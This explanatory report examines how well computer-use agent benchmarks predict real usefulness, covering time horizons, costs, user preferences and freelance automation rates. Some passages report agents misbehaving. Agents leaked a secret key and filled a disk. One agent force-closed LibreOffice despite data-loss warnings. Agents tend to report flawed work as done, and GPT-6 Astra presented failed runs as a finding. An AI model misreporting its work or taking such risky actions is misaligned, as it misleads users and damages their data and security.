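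### Measuring ability by task length

METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do autonomously, measures capability in hours and minutes instead. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model itself may be much faster or slower.

To find it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's horizon, then

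chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × log₂(h / t)))

The slope β is a measure of how much harder tasks get as they get longer. At METR's typical value of 0.6, the odds of failure rise by a factor of 1.8 each time task length doubles.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons for nine benchmarks. The horizons for OSWorld and WebArena were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning but were growing at similar rates, which put computer use about two years behind.

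The OSWorld estimate is rough. METR had only overall scores, so it couldn't estimate β and assumed it was 0.6. It divided the human times from *OSWorld* by the human success rate, 0.7236, to allow for tasks that people had failed. It then looked for the horizon that would produce each agent's actual score.

The table applies a simplified version of the method to both OSWorld benchmarks to test whether the method gives consistent answers. It treats every task as if it had the benchmark's median length, which is 2.6 minutes for OSWorld after METR's correction and 96 minutes for OSWorld 2.0.

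| Model | OSWorld-Verified | Implied horizon | OSWorld 2.0, strict | Implied horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 9 minutes | 4.6% | 3 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 8 minutes | 8.3% | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | 17 minutes | 20.6% | 20 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 21 minutes | 36.1% | 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | 17 minutes | 39.6% | 59 minutes |

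The close match for Opus 4.8 is striking, given how much its two scores and the lengths of the tasks differ. Longer tasks may explain a good part of the drop from 83.5% to 20.6%.

The other models' horizons match less closely across the two benchmarks. The longest is less than three times the shortest on OSWorld-Verified, but about twenty times the shortest on OSWorld 2.0. The scores for Fable 5 and Opus 5 come from a later release of OSWorld 2.0, but the change of release can't explain a difference this large.

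Saturation probably explains some of it. If a tenth of the OSWorld-Verified tasks are impossible, Fable 5's success rate on the rest is about 96%. That assumption alone roughly quadruples its horizon, from 21 minutes to 89. METR's software tasks have a similar problem. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a horizon estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

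The method also works only if task length predicts difficulty. A crude check is to compare OSWorld 2.0 results on tasks of under 45 minutes with results on tasks of roughly two and a half hours. This gives a β of about 0.8 for GPT-5.5 and 0.7 for Opus 4.7, close to METR's assumption, but only 0.1 for Sonnet 4.6. METR considers values below 0.25 too low for a horizon to mean much. These estimates depend on one or two finished tasks in the longer group, so Sonnet's low value could easily be due to chance.

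*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 software tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same is true of desktop tasks, an agent could gain many minutes of horizon on OSWorld with only a modest improvement in ability.

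The growth rate of time horizons seems more dependable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the human times behind METR's software estimates. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Human times for computer use are at least as uncertain, since OSWorld timed students new to the software and OSWorld 2.0 relied on annotators' estimates of how long skilled users would take.

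The first follow-up experiment METR listed in 2025 was to get task-by-task results for benchmarks including OSWorld, so that it could measure β instead of assuming it. Stanford AIMS Lab now publishes such results, and matching them with the human time for each task would show whether a time horizon is meaningful for short desktop jobs.

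## Judging how far a score carries over to real work

A benchmark score measures how well an agent did on one set of tasks under one set of rules. How useful the agent would be at work also depends on whether the user's tasks resemble the benchmark's, on costs the score leaves out, and on how much trouble a failure causes.

### Whose work the tasks represent

Companies rarely publish their complete workflows, which often involve private data and in-house software, so XLANG Lab had to work out for itself what long computer jobs look like. A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. They learned each field from YouTube tutorials, official documentation and experimenting with the software, then based the tasks on Reddit discussions, tutorials and their own daily work.

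Tasks written this way can be realistic, but someone who learned mechanical design from tutorials may not know which parts of the job take an engineer the most time. The annotators' own surroundings also seem to have influenced which tasks they chose. The paper lists 23 websites that the lab built for individual workflows, and nine of them relate to university life, including a course planner, a homework portal and an insurance site for international students. Research and education, together with creative production, account for over 40% of the tasks.

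The benchmark covers many programs, but most of them in only a few tasks. Of the 108 tasks, 62 require the Chrome browser, while most specialised programs appear in one to three. FreeCAD and KiCad, which engineers use to design parts and circuit boards, appear in two each. An agent could fail all four of those tasks and lose less than four points, so an engineering firm would learn very little from the overall score about how well the agent could do the firm's work.

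XLANG Lab also tried to connect the tasks to the economy by matching each one to a family of occupations. GPT-5.5 helped write the matching rules, which are based on keywords, typical programs and descriptions of work activities. The lab then used wage bills (the total pay in an occupation) as a rough measure of economic value. Document preparation had the largest share, at 23.8%, followed by software and databases at 17.8% and finance and operations analysis at 16.3%.

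These shares show which kinds of paid work the tasks resemble, but not how much of that work an agent could do, because a few document tasks represent everything people in those occupations are paid to do. The shares also don't affect the score, since every task counts equally.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three other benchmarks of professional work and expected progress on them to go along with real usefulness. But the tasks were well defined and relatively self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that an agent could take over a whole profession. The tasks in OSWorld 2.0 are mostly like this too, although new information arrives during ten of them and six require the agent to ask the user something.

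### Time, money and side effects

In 2025, agents could complete a task correctly and still be too slow to use. Abhyankar and colleagues describe an agent that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which should take a person under 30 seconds. On a sample of 37 OSWorld tasks, the agent they studied spent 75% to 94% of its time calling a language model to plan and review its steps. Later steps could take three times as long as early ones because each call included a history of the agent's earlier steps.

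They also compared 16 agents with their step-by-step record of how people solve the tasks. The leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. The best agent succeeded on 42.5% of tasks but scored only 17.4% on the strictest measure that penalised extra steps.

Agents have become much faster since then, at least compared with people. GPT-6 Astra's 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0 is less than half the 1.6 hours that the median task takes a skilled person. But the most capable models can still be slow. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on Artificial Analysis's general index of AI ability. That speed is acceptable for overnight work, but not for someone waiting for the answer.

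Failed attempts also cost money, so the table below divides the cost per attempt in the OSWorld 2.0 launch tests by the strict score to get the average cost per finished task.

| Model | Cost per attempt | Strict score | Cost per finished task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions per step | $72 | 20.6% | about $350 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions per step | $34 | 18.2% | about $185 |
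| GPT-5.5 | $26 | 13.0% | about $195 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $22 | 8.3% | about $270 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $6.60 | 4.6% | about $145 |
| MiniMax M3 | $2.40 | 4.6% | about $50 |

The best agent at launch, Opus 4.8, was also the most expensive per finished task. Each attempt cost about $72, the same as paying a person $45 an hour for 1.6 hours, and four out of five attempts failed.

The time needed to check MiniMax's work could offset its low price. It completed 5 of the 108 tasks, or about one in every 22 attempts. If a person needed ten minutes to check each attempt, they would spend more than three and a half hours checking for every finished task, compared with about 50 minutes for Opus 4.8.

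An agent can also finish a task and do damage along the way. XLANG Lab added checks to some of its tasks for side effects such as leaked passwords, damaged documents, a full disk, leftover background processes and weakened security settings. In one run, an agent uploaded a project to GitLab, a site for sharing code, without noticing that one of the files contained a secret key. In another, an agent saw that the computer had about 398 MB of free space, downloaded 372 MB of audio for a mixing job anyway, and ended up filling the disk.

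The lab reports these problems separately because they may not affect the task score. A company that had to replace a leaked key would probably consider them part of the result.

The lab also examined 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 for risky methods. The agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of them (45 by Opus and 27 by GPT-5.5), for example by forcing a program to close or changing system settings. Some of this is harmless, since closing a frozen program is often the right thing to do. But one agent repeatedly forced LibreOffice to close and ignored its warnings about recovering documents, which could have made a real user lose unsaved work.

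### Letting users choose the tasks and judge the results

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets users write the tasks and decide which agent did better. A user chooses Windows or Ubuntu, sets up the desktop with files or websites, and types an instruction. Two anonymous agents then attempt it on identical virtual machines. The user watches recordings of both, says whether each result is correct, and votes for one agent or a tie.

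The researchers kept 2,201 votes on 12 agents from 1,058 users. They turned the votes into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess, in which the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one side wins:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rating, at 1167, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 1140. That 27-point lead means users would prefer Sonnet 4 to 3.7 Sonnet about 54% of the time. Sonnet 4 led the lowest-rated agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 338 points, which means users would prefer Sonnet 4 about 88% of the time.

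The table shows the Arena's ranking of the five agents in the paper's comparison alongside their results on three fixed benchmarks. Online-Mind2Web, like WebVoyager, tests agents on live websites.

| Agent | Arena rating | Results judged correct | Arena order | OSWorld order | WebVoyager order | Online-Mind2Web order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 52.0% | 1 | 1 | not given | not given |
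| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 52.3% | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 49.9% | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Operator | 1064 | 37.4% | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1023 | 35.8% | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The Arena ranks these five agents in the same order as OSWorld, except that two neighbours swap places, although the paper describes "striking ranking reversals". (The paper's chart puts Operator ahead of UI-TARS-1.5 in the Arena, which contradicts the paper's ratings.) The Arena ranking differs more clearly from the web benchmarks. Operator led on WebVoyager and UI-TARS-1.5 led on Online-Mind2Web, but Arena users preferred Claude 3.7 Sonnet to both.

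CoAct-1, an agent that can write code as well as click, had the top score on OSWorld-Verified in July 2025, at about 60%. It came fifth in the Arena, where users judged 41.8% of its results correct. Wang and colleagues found that it did well on technical jobs but often chose the wrong tool for ordinary ones, and that the resulting errors didn't show in the recordings. CoAct-1 received only 110 votes, so the ten-point gap between its correctness rate and Sonnet 4's is about 1.9 standard errors and could be partly luck.

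The researchers also divided 1,000 of the users' tasks into those that resembled OSWorld's and those that didn't. UI-TARS-1.5 ranked higher on the OSWorld-like tasks than on the others, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet led on both sets. So a benchmark can overestimate an agent that suits its style of task.

Correctness was the best predictor of a user's vote. When both agents were correct, users showed no consistent preference for the one that took fewer steps or responded faster. They preferred agents that asked them one or two questions to agents that asked none or many.

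These preferences may not carry over fully to real work. Most of the participants, 821 of the 1,058, were paid crowd workers, who probably didn't need the results of the tasks they wrote. Someone with a deadline might care much more about speed. The agents are also all from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date.

### Results on paid work

Freelance projects are a more demanding test because somebody has already paid for the work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses projects that professionals had completed, such as architectural plans, animations and data analysis. The collection has 240 projects, together worth over $140,000 and representing more than 6,000 hours of work, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. Scale AI, the data company that built the benchmark with the Center for AI Safety, reports that the median project took a professional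 about 11.5 hours and was worth $200.

Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's. The headline score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. This makes the score strict, but the standard is what a paying client would accept, rather than a list of checkpoints.

The best automation rate was 2.5% when the benchmark came out in October 2025. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that a comparison Anthropic published in November put Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. On 240 projects, 41.3% is about 99 finished jobs, compared with six a year earlier.

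Some of the rise to 15.8% came from a better harness. The newer agents could write code and operate a desktop with over 30 professional programs. They had up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent critiqued the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was usually $50 per project, but $150 for Fable 5. If Fable 5 had spent its full budget every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950. However, the center set the limits so that most projects wouldn't reach them.

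The table below compares three models that have an automation rate and both kinds of score on OSWorld 2.0.

| Model | OSWorld 2.0, partial | OSWorld 2.0, strict | Remote Labor Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.9% | 36.1% | 15.8% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, and the strict score is a little over twice the automation rate for each model. Three models are too few to establish a rule, and Fable 5's OSWorld 2.0 scores come from a later release, but the strict score seems to be a much better guide to success on these projects than the partial score. OSWorld-Verified would have been a poor guide to the size of the difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% and Fable 5 scored 86.0%, yet Fable 5 completed almost twice as many freelance projects.

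Work inside an organisation is less self-contained than a freelance project. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye gave models jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. The researchers considered all of these tasks failures because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back for changes. All six models in Hong's November follow-up also fell short.

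Data on how people and companies use agents gives a broader but less direct picture. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) combined records of AI use from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, with 34.8 million US job postings. The study measured a company's exposure to agents by how closely its share price moved with total weekly agent use. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure predicted 2.11% lower growth in job postings over the following six months, with the decline concentrated in non-senior jobs.

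This suggests that agents are already affecting hiring, or that employers expect them to. It doesn't show which jobs the agents can finish, and share prices can move with agent use for other reasons. Demand for human work is also changing in ways that simple replacement wouldn't predict. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. A field trial that timed people doing the same jobs with and without a computer-use agent would measure usefulness more directly than any of this evidence.

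### When a score is too high or too low

A score overstates usefulness if the grader misses errors that would matter to the user. In one freelance project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it had used an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to be rendered from was crude and misshapen. An evaluator would have to open the 3D file to notice.

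The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to do this kind of inspection. It put the automation rate at 17.9% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% for Opus 4.8, while people had put them at 6.3% and 8.3%. The center had adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on earlier models, but it became far too generous when the models improved. A busy client who only looked at the picture might be just as generous.

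Agents tend to report flawed work as done, so the user often gets no warning. In one of Epoch AI's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. Astra then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

But a strict score can also understate usefulness, because it gives no credit for work that a person could finish in a few minutes. The OSWorld 2.0 expense claim, for example, had a wrong location and a few missing images. If the agent had stopped before submitting it, the user could have fixed both problems and still saved most of the time the task takes.

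Restricting agents to the screen can also make them look less useful than they are. Some OSWorld tasks can be done entirely in a terminal, and a user who wants 200 files renamed won't mind if the agent uses a script. A test without code measures how well the agent can operate a GUI, which matters for software that has no other interface. For other jobs, it may underestimate what the agent could do with all its tools. However, CoAct-1's results in the Arena show that more tools don't always help.

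### How the same score can save or waste time

Whether partly correct work is useful depends on how long it takes to find and fix the mistakes. A simple formula is

time saved = time to do the job by hand − time to write the instruction − time to check − time to repair

Suppose two people each give an agent a job with 20 items. Each item would take four minutes by hand, so each job would take 80 minutes. The agent gets 15 items right in each job. If each item is one equally weighted checkpoint, the agent's partial score on each job is 75% and its strict score is zero.

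The first person is a designer who wants 20 product photos cropped and placed in a catalogue. A badly cropped photo is easy to spot, so checking all 20 takes five minutes, and redoing one takes four minutes.

The second is a bookkeeper who wants 20 invoices entered in the accounts. A wrong amount looks like a right one, so the bookkeeper has to compare every entry with its invoice, which takes three minutes per entry. Fixing a wrong entry takes five minutes, because the bookkeeper has to reverse it before entering the correct one.

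| | Designer | Bookkeeper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the instruction | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Checking 20 items | 5 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Repairing 5 items | 20 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Total with the agent | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Doing the job by hand | 80 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Time saved | 50 minutes | −10 minutes |

The designer saves 50 minutes and the bookkeeper loses 10. With these numbers, the designer would save time at any partial score above 12.5%, while the bookkeeper would need a score above 85%. If the bookkeeper still had to check every entry, even a perfect agent would save only 15 minutes.

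The bookkeeper could skip the checking and finish in five minutes. But the five wrong entries would stay in the accounts, and if each took 20 minutes to trace and correct later, the job would take 105 minutes in total. Some mistakes, such as paying the wrong supplier, could also lose a lot of money.

The bookkeeper gets the large saving only when the agent is reliable enough that nobody needs to check every entry. An average score can't show that, because the agent has to succeed nearly every time it does the job.

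Work like the designer's can be handed over sooner. Epoch AI has already dropped the task of making a basic chart from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates chart-making in its daily work, where a person can presumably spot a bad chart in a few seconds and ask for another.
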